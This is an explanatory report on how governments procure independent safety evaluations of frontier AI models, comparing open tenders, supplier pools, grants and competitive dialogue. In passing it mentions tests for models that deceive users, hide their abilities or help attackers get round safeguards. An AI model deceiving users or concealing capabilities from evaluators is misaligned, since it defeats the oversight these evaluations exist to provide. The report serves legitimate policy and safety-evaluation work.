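# How governments can buy independent safety evaluations of frontier AI models under public procurement rules

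## What governments buy, and the rules they buy under

In an independent safety evaluation, an organisation other than the company that built an AI model tests whether the model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. Governments want these tests mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because a model that writes software well may also help someone break into a network. Most public bodies lack enough specialists to do all the testing themselves, so they hire outside organisations. They usually have to do this under procurement law, which sets rules for advertising a contract, comparing the bids and justifying the choice.

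In this report, the buyer is the public body, known in law as the contracting authority. The evaluator is the outside organisation that assesses the model, and the developer is the company that built it.

Procurement law works best when a buyer can describe in advance what it wants. That is easy for printers but much harder for a test of a model that does not exist yet, using methods that may be out of date within a year. Much of the practical trouble in buying evaluations comes from this difficulty.

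### What an evaluation contract contains

The EU has published a fairly detailed description of what it wants to buy. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is a tender notice named after the law it supports. The notice sought contractors for the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It covered five kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and a looser category of "sociotechnical" risks. The tasks are much the same for each.

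An evaluation starts with a risk model, a written account of how harm would come about. For cyber offence, the steps might be finding a flaw in a company's software, writing code that exploits it, moving through the company's network, and stealing data. The evaluator and buyer ask where human attackers now get stuck and whether an AI model could get them past that point. They then set thresholds, the levels of ability at which the buyer would consider the risk to have changed. The tests come afterwards, because a score means little until they have decided which scores would be alarming.

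The AI Office wanted two sorts of test: new ones that stay private to the Commission, and existing public ones that the contractor fits into the risk model. Public tests are cheaper and let outsiders compare results, but developers train models on public text, so a model may score well because it has already seen the answers. The contractor also writes a reference procedure and a reporting template, because two teams testing two models could otherwise easily produce figures that can't be compared. The work also includes complex tests on demand and regular briefings on new models, incidents and testing techniques. A sixth lot covers shared software and cloud computing for tests in which a model acts as an agent, taking many steps with tools.

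### Kinds of test

The word "evaluation" covers several quite different activities, with different costs.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. For example, the evaluator might put the model on a practice network with deliberate flaws and record how far it gets. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's full ability with tools, better prompts or further training. A buyer can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the tester made too little effort. Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has the choice, such as whether it deceives its user to finish a task. Other tests check safeguards, such as whether the model still refuses a dangerous request after a user has rephrased it fifty times.

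Red-teaming is open-ended testing in which people or programs act as attackers and look for any way to make the model cause harm. It finds problems that a fixed test misses, but two red teams may find different problems.

In an uplift study, the evaluator randomly splits volunteers into two groups, gives both the same harmful task or a safe substitute for it, and lets only one group use the model. The uplift is the difference in results. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it. The evaluator needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size at the usual 5% significance level. Recruiting and supervising 200 people costs far more than rerunning an automated test, which is a good reason to order uplift studies one at a time.

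White-box evaluations examine a model's internal computations, so they need deeper access than an ordinary customer gets. The AI Office named them alongside red-teaming and uplift studies in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), an invitation to a workshop on evaluators' qualifications.

### Who buys, and why they hire outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), runs evaluations itself and also pays partners. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) is the award notice for a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research think tank. The EU AI Office has more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, but that includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, and AI safety is one of six units.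 The equivalent US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and has relied a good deal on testing agreements with developers.

Governments hire outside evaluators partly because the work requires a range of skills. Someone who can design a fair test of whether a model helps with a pathogen can rarely also build a realistic corporate network for a model to attack, and the AI Office wants both. Demand is also uneven, with quiet weeks followed by two large releases in a fortnight. And a public body is badly placed to review itself. DSIT's notice *Justification* (2025) reports that the department paid SaferAI, a Paris organisation, £63,542.92 to review the AI Security Institute's risk assessment methods.

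A government that contracts out all its testing will struggle to tell a good evaluator from one that only seems good, so it makes sense to keep some testing in-house even where outsiders could do it more cheaply.

### Three ways of paying for a test

Evaluators get paid in different ways, but only payment by the government is a public purchase. Under both EU and UK law, a public contract must be for pecuniary interest, meaning that the supplier gets something of value in return. This is usually cash, though free computing or exclusive data rights might also count.

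Developers also pay evaluators because a law or a promise obliges them to. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers can use external evaluations to show that they comply with the AI Act. Procurement law does not apply because the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, but the regulator may still set conditions. In June 2026 the AI Office was asking experts how independent such evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have. The European Commission treated that question separately from its own power under the AI Act to appoint independent experts.

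Some testing involves no payment. A developer gives a public institute access to a model, often before release, and the institute's staff test it. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements for such access with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Because the government is not buying anything, it has nothing to put out to tender. But if the institute hires a contractor to help with the testing, procurement rules apply to that contract as they would to any other purchase.

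### What "independent" means

An independent evaluator needs freedom from the developer, which means no fees, shares or staff ties that would give it a reason to avoid a bad result. It also needs freedom from the buyer's policy interest. The EU's AI Office, for example, both regulates general-purpose models and promotes the uptake of AI across Europe, and the European Commission lists an "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination" unit beside the "AI Safety" one. A buyer in that position may prefer a reassuring result or, while it builds an enforcement case, an alarming one. The evaluator also has a commercial interest of its own. A firm that sells cyber tests benefits from finding that more cyber tests are needed, and from building a test suite that only it can run.

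Procurement law covers these conflicts of interest unevenly. The EU Financial Regulation (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal) requires EU institutions to check that a bidder has no "professional conflicting interests". Income from a developer whose model the bidder will test would be an obvious example. Separate rules cover buyers' own staff who stand to gain personally from an award. Neither covers the interest that a ministry or regulator has as an institution. Contract terms have to protect against that, for example by giving the evaluator a right to publish its findings or by fixing a method that the buyer cannot change after seeing the results.

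### Which law binds which buyer

Directive 2014/24/EU sets common procurement rules for public bodies in EU member states, and each country turns them into national law. A ministry in Paris or Berlin would follow these rules when buying evaluations. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it follows the Financial Regulation instead, which has almost the same procedures and uses the Directive's value thresholds.

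The UK's *Procurement Act 2023* has been in force since 24 February 2025. It applies to England, Wales and Northern Ireland, as the law firm Ashurst notes in its briefing *The Procurement Act 2023*. Scotland has its own rules. US federal agencies, including CAISI, buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which does not cover grants or cooperative agreements.

| Law | Buyers | Value at which the fuller rules start (central government, services) | Where a losing bidder can go |
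|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2014/24/EU | Public bodies in EU member states | €140,000 | National review bodies and courts |
| EU Financial Regulation | EU institutions, including the AI Office | €140,000 | Court of Justice of the European Union |
| Procurement Act 2023 | UK public bodies outside Scotland, including the AI Security Institute | £135,018 | High Court |
| Federal Acquisition Regulation | US federal agencies, including CAISI | $350,000, with simpler procedures below | Government Accountability Office or Court of Federal Claims |

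The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement underlies these laws. Its parties open public contracts above set values to one another's suppliers. The EU and UK thresholds change every two years because of the agreement, most recently through the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2152* (2025) and, in the UK, regulations summarised in *PPN 023* (2025), a government policy note. For evaluations, the agreement mainly affects who may bid. The EU, the UK and the US are all parties, so an American evaluator can often compete in London or Brussels on equal terms, though only for the services each party has agreed to cover. DSIT marked its £5 million contract, which it classed as research services, as outside the agreement. It marked the £63,542.92 review as covered, which looks like a mistake because the sum is far below the agreement's minimum.

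### The basic rules

Three principles apply throughout EU procurement law. *Fundamental EU procurement principles*, a summary from Sweden's transport agency, Trafikverket, explains them in plain language. Equal treatment means that bidders get the same information at the same time, so a buyer cannot tip off a favoured laboratory about which models it will test first. Transparency requires the buyer to publish the contract and the basis for its choice, but not the test questions, since buyers may require bidders to keep confidential material secret. Proportionality rules out requirements that the job does not need, such as ten years' experience of testing frontier models when the field is barely that old.

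How much of procurement law applies depends on the contract's value. The buyer has to count the whole contract, including options and renewals, and may not split it to stay under the threshold. EU institutions can use a simpler negotiated procedure for contracts below the threshold.

Buyers then have to assess the bidder separately from the bid. They use selection criteria to judge the bidder's legal standing, finances, and technical and professional ability, and award criteria to judge the bid itself. For example, selection criteria would cover whether a firm has run cyber evaluations before, and award criteria would cover whether its plan for this suite would catch a model that hides its abilities. For the £5 million contract, DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value (wider benefits to society) 10%.

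Losing bidders can challenge the result in court. Under the Financial Regulation, the buyer must give them its grounds and then normally wait 10 days before signing, or 15 if it doesn't notify them electronically. Bidders it has not rejected outright can also ask for the winner's name, price and relative advantages. DSIT named the High Court as the review body for its contract, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, named the Court of Justice in one of its notices. A buyer therefore needs written reasons that it can defend to a judge unfamiliar with red-team reports. This may push it towards criteria that are easy to score, such as the number of staff with doctorates.

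### The award procedures

Current EU rules offer these routes, and the UK has counterparts to most of them:

- In an open procedure, any supplier may bid, in one stage, against a specification that the buyer has fixed in advance.
- In a dynamic purchasing system, the buyer admits every qualified supplier to an electronic pool and awards each contract, or call-off, by a small competition inside it.
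- A framework agreement settles the terms for later call-offs with one or more chosen suppliers.
- In a competitive dialogue, the buyer works out the solution in talks with several bidders before asking for final bids.
- In a competitive procedure with negotiation, bidders submit first offers and then negotiate them with the buyer within fixed minimum requirements.
- In a direct award, the buyer gives the contract to one supplier without a call for competition.
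- An innovation partnership covers both developing something not yet on the market and buying the result.
- The research exemption takes some research and development services outside procurement law altogether.
- In pre-commercial procurement, the buyer pays several competing suppliers for phased research and leaves any purchase of the product to a later contract.

The UK has merged its old multi-stage procedures, including competitive dialogue and innovation partnership, into one "competitive flexible procedure" that the buyer designs, according to the government's training guide, *Module 3 procurement procedures*. In September 2026 the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* announced a draft regulation that would cut the EU's five procedures to three, including one for developing and buying innovative solutions. The EU's present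 rules stand until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

### An example purchase

A hypothetical contract makes these procedures easier to compare. A buyer has €1.5 million for three years of cyber-offence evaluations, including a private test suite, a test of each major new model, and red-teaming on demand. The budget is realistic, since the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the AI Office's tender at €9,080,000 for six lots, an average of about €1.5 million a lot. It is also more than ten times the €140,000 threshold, so a buyer in an EU central government could not treat it as a small purchase.

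Each part poses a different problem for the buyer. The suite is development work that the buyer probably cannot specify in detail. The model tests are routine, but nobody knows how many there will be. If half the budget goes on them, there is €62,500 for each test at four major releases a year, and €25,000 at ten. Red-teaming is likely to be most urgent at short notice, when a new model does something the suite does not cover. If the buyer fixes one total price, the evaluator bears the risk of a busy year and may respond by testing less thoroughly. If the buyer pays per test, the money could run out before the end of the third year.

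## Open tenders, supplier pools and grants

An open procedure requires the buyer to settle nearly everything before it receives any bids, so it suits regular briefings better than tests of unreleased models. Governments have still bought evaluations this way, as well as through standing pools of suppliers, and have funded some of the underlying research with grants.

### How an open procedure runs

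The buyer first estimates the contract's value and writes the tender documents: the specification, the selection criteria, the award criteria with their weights, and usually a draft contract. It can publish an advance notice to tell suppliers that a tender is coming. The tender starts when the buyer publishes a contract notice, on Tenders Electronic Daily in the EU or Find a Tender in the UK. Any supplier can then read the documents free of charge.

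Under Directive 2014/24/EU, suppliers normally get at least 35 days to bid, or 30 if they can bid electronically. They can send questions, and the buyer publishes its answers to everyone. If one firm asks whether "major new model" includes models that anyone can download, its rivals learn the answer too.

After the deadline, the buyer rules out any bidder with a disqualifying record, such as a fraud conviction. It then checks the others against the selection criteria and scores the bids. When there are many bids, it may save time by scoring first and checking only the likely winner's documents. The buyer may ask a bidder to clear up an ambiguity, but it may not negotiate. If the best bid for a set of cyber tests has a weak plan for finding out whether a model can move through a network unaided, the buyer can give the plan a lower score but can't ask for a better one. It then announces its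 decision, gives losing bidders their 10 days or so to object, and signs the contract.

An open tender is useful in a young field because its public notice can reach evaluators the buyer has never heard of. No buyer has a complete list of the people who can test a model for biological or cyber risks.

### The AI Office's €9.08 million tender

The AI Office's tender for technical assistance on AI safety (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032) almost certainly followed the open procedure. The "OP" in its reference presumably stands for "open procedure", since the same department used it in the reference for another European Commission tender, *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots* (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095), whose specifications are headed "Open procedure".

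The AI Office announced the tender in spring 2025, and the Future of Life Institute told its newsletter readers that they could sign up for details. The call opened in July and bids were due on 25 August (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*), which gave suppliers between five and eight weeks to bid. The money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. Work on at least one part started in January 2026, when Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, held the inception meeting for its project, which runs to the end of 2028.

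The AI Office waited at least four months after the bids came in, and eight or nine months after the advance notice, for that contractor to start. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, while bidders were still writing their bids. The specification dates from that summer but has to serve until the end of 2028, by which time the models under test may have little in common with those it was written for.

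The AI Office dealt with this partly by setting out in the contract how the two sides would choose tests, without listing the tests. Each of the five risk lots starts with workshops on the risk model and thresholds, which then guide the choice of tests. This is a mild form of functional specification, in which the buyer describes the result it needs and leaves the method open.

Bidders can roughly price several of the other tasks in advance, such as workshops, reporting templates and regular briefings. The cost of fitting public tests into the risk model is also fairly predictable, because the tests already exist. SecureBio (2026), an organisation that works on biological threats and belongs to the winning team for the weapons lot, will fit its own Virology Capabilities Test into the risk model. It will also write new tests for threats that current ones miss, and measure human experts' scores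 so that the AI Office can compare models with them. New tests are harder to price, since the gaps only become clear once the risk model exists.

The need for red-teaming and uplift studies is the hardest to predict, and the AI Office bought them on demand. The contractor agrees in advance to do this work, and the AI Office orders it when a model gives cause for concern. But the contractor has to keep scarce specialists available for orders that may never come, so it will either charge for this or let them go and hire in a hurry later.

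### What the lots did

The split into six lots probably made a big difference to who could bid. A supplier can bid for just one lot, and the buyer picks a winner for each. Under the Directive, a buyer may normally require a yearly turnover of up to twice the contract's value. For a single contract worth €9.08 million, a national ministry could have asked for about €18 million, which would shut out most specialist evaluators. For a €1.5 million lot, it could ask for no more than €3 million.

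Winners have announced three of the six lots:

| Lot | Risk | Lead contractor | Partners and subcontractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | FAR.AI | SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp |
| 2 | Cyber offence | Capgemini | Wavestone, Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group | TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, academics from Leiden and Oxford |

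The lead contractors are very different organisations. FAR.AI is a nonprofit founded in 2022 that researches AI safety. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) describes its team for lot 1, which combines its own red-teamers with biosecurity specialists and experts in risk modelling. Capgemini is a consultancy with more than 410,000 staff (Capgemini, 2026). Its partners are Wavestone, another consultancy, and LNE, France's national measurement laboratory. LNE is a sensible partner because the consortium aims to standardise the testing of models' offensive cyber abilities, as *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports (Woollacott, 2026).

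FAR.AI and Technopolis announced their lots in early February 2026, but Capgemini did not announce its lot until 5 November. Firms sometimes announce contracts long after signing them, so the cyber work may not have started late. FAR.AI is also a red-teaming subcontractor on lot 4, which covers harmful manipulation, but none of these announcements names a lead contractor for lots 3, 4 or 6.

Dividing the purchase also has drawbacks. The AI Office now has to manage several teams, and the notice gives each risk lot its own reference procedure and reporting template. Unless the Office reconciles them, a "high" result for cyber offence may not mean the same as a "high" result for manipulation. If the sixth lot's shared software for agent tests is late, the other contractors will have to build their own or wait. And although the lots made room for small specialists, some suppliers still recur.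 FAR.AI appears in two lots, and SecureBio already had an award for similar work from CAISI in the US.

### The UK's chemical and biological tender

The UK had used an open procedure a year earlier, on a smaller scale. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) offered a single £950,000 contract to develop the AI Security Institute's tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology. DSIT published the notice on 13 August 2024 and closed bidding 31 days later, on 13 September. Like the AI Office, it held much of its bidding period in August, which makes it hard for university groups to get signatures from people on holiday.

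The contractor would help calibrate automated graders, which are programs that mark a model's written answers. Someone has to check their marks against those of human experts, because a grader that can't distinguish a working method from a plausible wrong one will give a misleading score. The contractor would also support uplift studies and run "compliance evaluations", which presumably measure how often a model goes along with harmful requests.

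DSIT also had other ways to limit the damage from an outdated specification. The contract lasted 12 months, with six more if both sides agreed, so the specification had to stay current for 18 months at most. DSIT also said it would accept variants, which are bids that meet the need in a different way from the one the buyer had in mind, so a bidder could offer a better method without breaking the rules. However, variants only help a buyer that can recognise the better method, and a short contract means the buyer must soon run another competition or do without the service.

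### Framework agreements and dynamic purchasing systems

A buyer that needs several evaluations a year can use a framework agreement to avoid a full tender each time. It runs one full competition to choose one or more suppliers and fix the terms, usually for no more than four years, and then places orders. If the framework has several suppliers, the buyer can offer each order to the top-ranked one first or hold a short competition among them. The European Central Bank used both methods in frameworks it announced in 2026. Ranking is the rule for 11 lots, and a twelfth uses competitions. The agreements last three years and extend for a fourth unless the bank decides otherwise.

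The value of a framework is the maximum that the buyer may spend, as the European Commission explains in a notice for one of its own frameworks. An evaluator can therefore win a place on a €1 million framework and earn very little.

Ranking is attractive for evaluations because it is fast. The terms already exist, so the top-ranked evaluator could start on a new model within days. But the list of suppliers is closed, so an evaluator that sets up in the framework's second year can't join. Four years is a long time in this field. FAR.AI was less than four years old when it announced its AI Office contract.

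A dynamic purchasing system solves that problem by letting any supplier that meets the selection criteria apply at any time. The buyer normally has to decide on an application within 10 working days. For each contract, the buyer then invites every supplier in the relevant category to bid. The Directive sets a minimum of 10 days for these bids, compared with 30 or 35 in an open procedure.

These pools are meant for commonly used purchases that the market already offers in a suitable form. Rerunning an existing test on a new model might qualify. A private set of tests for a risk that nobody has yet measured probably doesn't, although a buyer could argue that it is buying AI consultancy, which is common enough to qualify. In the UK, the Procurement Act 2023 has replaced these pools with similar "dynamic markets", but pools that predate the Act can run until February 2029 at the latest.

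### Call-offs in the UK

DSIT awarded its £5 million contract for cyber and autonomy evaluations through RM6200, a central government supplier pool for AI services. It received 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms, including the winner, Rethink Priorities UK. This is good evidence of a competitive market for such work, at least for contracts of this size.

DSIT filed the award notice under the heading for contracts without a prior call for competition, which also covers direct awards, because a call-off from a pool needs no public notice of its own. Anyone using that heading to separate competitive purchases from direct awards would therefore miss this one, which had 18 bidders.

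DSIT initially estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million and recorded a final value of £5 million. It gave no reason for the increase and recorded no options to extend the contract. If firms saw only the lower figure, those that didn't bid because the contract seemed too small would have some reason to feel aggrieved.

The weights of 70 for quality, 20 for price and 10 for social value make it hard for a cheap, mediocre bid to win. Under a common formula, the lowest price earns all 20 price marks and the others earn marks in proportion. Suppose one bidder scores 80% for quality and bids £5 million, and a rival scores 65% and bids £4 million. The first gets 56 marks for quality and 16 for price, a total of 72. The second gets 45.5 and 20, a total of 65.5. If they tie on social value, the second would have to bid less than about £2.4 million to win. The 15-point gap in quality largely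 decides the result, so the buyer needs people who can tell whether the gap is real.

DSIT has made several smaller purchases in a similar way. DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) records a contract with Faculty, a London AI company, to map how attackers might get round the safeguards of selected closed models. The attached "order form" suggests that this was a call-off too. DSIT (2026) contracted RAND Europe, a research institute, to provide methods for monitoring the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, which is related to model evaluation but doesn't test any particular model. A third contract paid a company called Smarter Society to run a fund.

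| Contractor | Work | Value | Bids closed | Work began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | Survey of model safeguards | £298,000 to £900,000 | 16 September 2024 | 11 November 2024 |
| Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside evaluations | £2.3 million | 9 October 2024 | 21 October 2024 |
| RAND Europe | Monitoring AI risks in infrastructure | £348,959 | 5 December 2025 | 5 January 2026 |

Work on these call-offs began between 12 days and eight weeks after bids closed, compared with more than four months for the AI Office. These were smaller jobs, so part of the difference would exist under any procedure. But call-offs also take less time because the buyer checked its suppliers when they joined the pool, and countries may drop the waiting period before signature. DSIT gave 21 October 2024 as both the award date and the start date for Smarter Society.

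This speed makes the purchases harder for outsiders to follow. DSIT published its notice of the Smarter Society award on 9 October 2025, six months after the contract had ended. An evaluator outside the pool could have learned of the competition only long after it was too late to take part.

### Funds, bounties and grants

The Smarter Society contract was a way to pay evaluators without a separate competition for each. The AI Security Institute wanted outside evaluations "to massively increase the number" in its collection (DSIT, 2025), and DSIT held a single competition to hire a company to run the fund that would pay for them. The £2.3 million probably includes money to pass on to evaluators as well as the company's fee, since it would be a lot for five months of administration alone.

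This arrangement saves the buyer from running dozens of small tenders, but it takes decisions outside the procurement rules. If the administrator chooses whom to pay, evaluators it turns down may have no formal way to challenge the decision. If the department chooses and the administrator only sends the money, a court might well treat the payments as the department's own contracts.

A fund of this sort can pay by bounty. The buyer publishes what it wants, such as a new practice network that a model must break into, and the checks a submission must pass. It then pays a set sum for each submission that passes, so it pays only for finished work. Bounties may also attract people who would never fill in a tender, but contributors risk working for nothing. Bounties are a poor way to collect tests that must stay private, because contributors know the answers to their own tests and the buyer has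 little control over people it has no contract with. This is a particular problem for tests about biological weapons, where the questions may themselves be dangerous.

With a grant, the recipient proposes the work. DSIT (2025) opened the AISI Challenge Fund in July 2025, and researchers anywhere in the world could apply for £50,000 to £200,000 to work on the safe development of AI. DSIT listed AISI's priorities but welcomed proposals on other subjects. It published the call on a contracts website, with the procedure marked as "GRANT".

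A buyer that awards a grant gives up the right to a particular result. Under the Directive, merely financing an activity does not usually count as procurement, even if the funder can reclaim money spent on something else. But the funder can't usually insist that a researcher test next month's model. It also has less say over whether the results stay private, since academics generally expect to publish. If the conditions require a specified set of tests by a specified date, the grant starts to look like a contract, and a rival evaluator could argue that the buyer should have held a competition. Similarly, a US federal agency has to use a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire something for its own direct benefit or use.

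Grants aren't necessarily quick, either. The Challenge Fund closed to applications on 1 August 2025, and DSIT gave a start date of 1 April 2026, eight months later. It gave the same day as the end date, so this may be a placeholder. Grants suit work that the buyer doesn't yet know how to specify, such as finding ways to detect a model that hides its abilities. A regulator that needs a report on a named model by a certain date should buy the report instead of funding it through a grant.

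### The €1.5 million purchase

The hypothetical buyer from the previous section wants to buy three years of cyber-offence evaluations. In the simplest open procedure, it writes one specification and asks each bidder for one total price. If it publishes the notice on 1 March and takes as long as the AI Office did, it can expect a start in August or September.

Once the contract is awarded, the buyer can add work without a new competition only within limits. Suppose the specification calls for 12 model tests, four a year, but developers release ten major models a year. The buyer then needs 18 more tests to cover them all. The Directive allows small changes to a services contract if their total value stays below both 10% of the original contract value and the procurement threshold. Ten per cent of €1.5 million is €150,000, so for a central government buyer the €140,000 threshold is the tighter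 limit. At €40,000 a test, that pays for only three more tests. Larger changes are possible in some cases, for instance if the original contract clearly provides for them, but the buyer has to anticipate the need before the contract is signed.

Splitting the contract into lots and ordering tests on demand eases this. The buyer could make the suite one lot, at a fixed €500,000, and put the model tests and red-teaming in a second lot as a framework with a €1 million ceiling. Bidders for the second lot would quote prices for a standard test and a red-teaming exercise. If those were €40,000 and €60,000, testing four releases a year would cost €480,000 over three years and leave enough for eight exercises. Testing ten releases a year would cost €1.2 million, which is over the ceiling, so the buyer would have to choose which models to test. That is still better than paying for a fixed list of 12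 tests that turn out to be the wrong ones.

With on-demand pricing, the buyer has to guess how much of each service it will order before it can compare bids. Suppose it assumes 20 tests and five exercises. One firm quotes €30,000 a test and €90,000 an exercise, for a total of €1.05 million. Another quotes €40,000 and €60,000, for a total of €1.1 million, so the first firm looks cheaper. If the buyer actually orders ten of each, the first firm costs €1.2 million and the second €1 million. A bidder that predicts the actual orders better than the buyer can exploit this by charging little for whatever the buyer overestimates. The buyer can protect itself by testing its comparison formula on several plausible mixes of orders before publishing it.

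If the buyer uses a supplier pool instead, it could buy the suite in one call-off, then hold a small competition each year for the model tests, updating the specification to reflect what it has learned. Judging by the UK's record, the evaluator would start work between two weeks and two months after bids close. This is quick enough for a year's programme of tests but too slow for red-teaming a model that is already public, so each yearly contract would still need an on-demand clause.

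The drawback of an open pool is that suppliers must bid repeatedly. If 18 firms each spend ten days bidding for one contract, they use 180 days of specialist time, worth €216,000 at €1,200 a day. That is more than 40% of the price of a €500,000 suite, and the 17 losing firms are not paid for their work. Small evaluators can't do this often, so they will bid less or raise their rates. After a few rounds, the buyer may have a long list of suppliers but only two or three that still bid.

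## Competitive dialogue

In a competitive dialogue, the buyer discusses possible solutions with a few shortlisted bidders while they are still competing. The AI Office held its equivalent talks, the workshops on the risk model, only after the award, when it had one team per lot and could not check that team's answers against a rival's.

### When a buyer may use it

Under Article 26(4) of Directive 2014/24/EU, a buyer may use either a competitive dialogue or a competitive procedure with negotiation if its purchase meets any one of five conditions. The Financial Regulation gives the AI Office much the same choice.

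A buyer qualifies for competitive dialogue if it can't meet its needs without adapting readily available solutions. Buying a private suite of cyber tests clearly meets this condition, because the ready-made tests are public and none follows the buyer's own risk model. Rerunning an existing test on a new model doesn't meet it, because the evaluator changes almost nothing.

The buyer can also use competitive dialogue if the purchase includes design or innovative solutions. Building a practice network that no model has encountered is design work, and a test for a risk that nobody has yet measured is an innovative solution. Regular briefings on model releases don't meet this condition.

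A third ground covers contracts that the buyer cannot award without prior negotiation because of their nature, complexity, legal and financial make-up, or risks. This ground is harder to argue because the AI Office awarded evaluation lots through what was almost certainly an open procedure, and a disappointed supplier could point that out to a court. The buyer would need specific reasons to negotiate, such as uncertainty about who pays if an attack tool escapes from a practice network or what happens if a developer refuses access to its model.

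A buyer can also use a dialogue when it can't write a precise enough specification by reference to a standard or similar technical document. The AI Office was paying contractors to write a reference procedure for each risk, which suggests it had no standard to cite. Buyers should find it harder to justify a dialogue on this ground as those procedures come into use.

Under the last condition, the buyer can move to a dialogue if every bid in an open procedure breaks the rules or exceeds the budget that the buyer recorded beforehand. It doesn't need a new notice if it invites all the qualified bidders whose bids were formally in order, and nobody else. The failed tender will have taken several months by then.

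A government has two or three good grounds for using competitive dialogue to buy a new test suite, but none for routine testing. The Directive's preamble also advises against dialogues for off-the-shelf services that many suppliers can provide. A government that wants both a new test suite and routine testing should probably put them in separate lots. Otherwise, a rival supplier could argue that the government used the test suite to justify a dialogue for everything.

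Before 2014, EU law reserved competitive dialogue for "particularly complex" contracts. The current Directive made the procedure easier for buyers to justify, as Burnett and Oder note in *Competitive Dialogue*, a post for the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA).

### How a dialogue runs

Under Article 30 of the Directive, the buyer publishes a contract notice and, usually, a descriptive document, which together give its needs, the award criteria and a rough timetable. A descriptive document is less prescriptive than a specification. For cyber offence, the buyer might write that it wants early warning when a model can carry out an intrusion that now takes a skilled team a week, but leave open whether the evidence should come from practice networks, uplift studies or something else.

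The award criteria are fixed at this point, so the talks can change the buyer's choice of method but not how it will score the bids. A buyer that chose "number of test tasks" as a criterion would have to keep it, even if all the bidders explained that fifty good tasks are worth more than five hundred poor ones. A criterion such as "ability to distinguish a weak model from a weak test" is safer because it would make sense whichever method the buyer chose.

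Suppliers then have at least 30 days to ask to take part. The buyer checks them against the selection criteria and can limit the number it invites, normally to no fewer than three. If only two qualify, it may continue with those two.

The buyer talks to each bidder separately and can discuss any aspect of the purchase, including the method, the pricing, liability and who will own the tests. If the buyer said so at the start, it can hold the talks in rounds and drop the weakest proposals after each one, using the published award criteria.

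The buyer has to keep each bidder's ideas from the others. It may pass on a proposal only if the bidder agrees to share that particular information, so a general waiver signed on the first day doesn't count. Lawyers worry about cherry-picking, where the buyer takes one bidder's best idea and asks the others to price it. *Reflecting on 18 years of competitive dialogue* (2022), a legal paper from Copenhagen Business School, treats confidentiality and cherry-picking as one of the procedure's main legal issues.

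A buyer can break this rule without meaning to. Suppose one bidder proposes to look for hidden abilities by training a model a little further and checking whether its scores jump. If the buyer then asks the other two bidders what they would do about hidden abilities and whether they have considered further training, it reveals the first bidder's idea. A fixed list of questions, written before the first meeting and put to every bidder, would help to prevent this.

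The buyer can continue the dialogue until it has found one or more solutions that would meet its needs. It then closes the dialogue and asks the remaining bidders for complete final tenders based on what they proposed in the talks. The buyer may still ask a bidder to clarify or fine-tune its tender, but not to change anything essential. For instance, a bidder could explain how many times it will run each task, but could not replace its automated tests with an uplift study.

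The buyer must award the contract to the tender with the best price-quality ratio, so it can't choose on price alone. It may then settle the remaining terms with the winner, again without material changes. It can also pay bidders for taking part.

### How often buyers use it, and what it costs

Buyers rarely use competitive dialogue. According to the European Commission's evaluation of the procurement directives (2025), the open procedure accounted for 82% of awards above the EU thresholds in 2017–2024, up from 73% in 2006–2010. Restricted procedures, in which only shortlisted suppliers may bid, accounted for about 2% and direct awards for about 5%. The remaining 11% or so includes both dialogues and negotiated procedures that begin with a public notice.

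Buyers had launched more than 3,000 competitive dialogues when *Using competitive dialogue in EU public procurement* reviewed the procedure's first years. Local Government Lawyer, a trade publication, named France and the UK as by far the heaviest users, and linked the British figures partly to large government infrastructure programmes. Portugal, Spain and Belgium had used the procedure only 30 times between them.

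Dialogues then became less popular. Buccino, Iossa, Raganelli and colleagues (2020), in *Competitive dialogue*, analysed 1,242,090 award notices that buyers in 28 countries published between 2010 and 2017. They found that dialogues were more likely for larger contracts, for national buyers, and for construction, IT services and research and development. Dialogues were also more likely in countries that score well on innovation, but national income and perceived corruption did not help explain their use.

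An evaluation contract from a national ministry has most of the features that make a competitive dialogue more likely, except size. The notices for the AI Office's and DSIT's evaluation contracts show open tenders, call-offs and direct awards, but no dialogues. These few notices from two buyers don't rule out a dialogue elsewhere, but for now the evidence on how dialogues work has to come from other fields.

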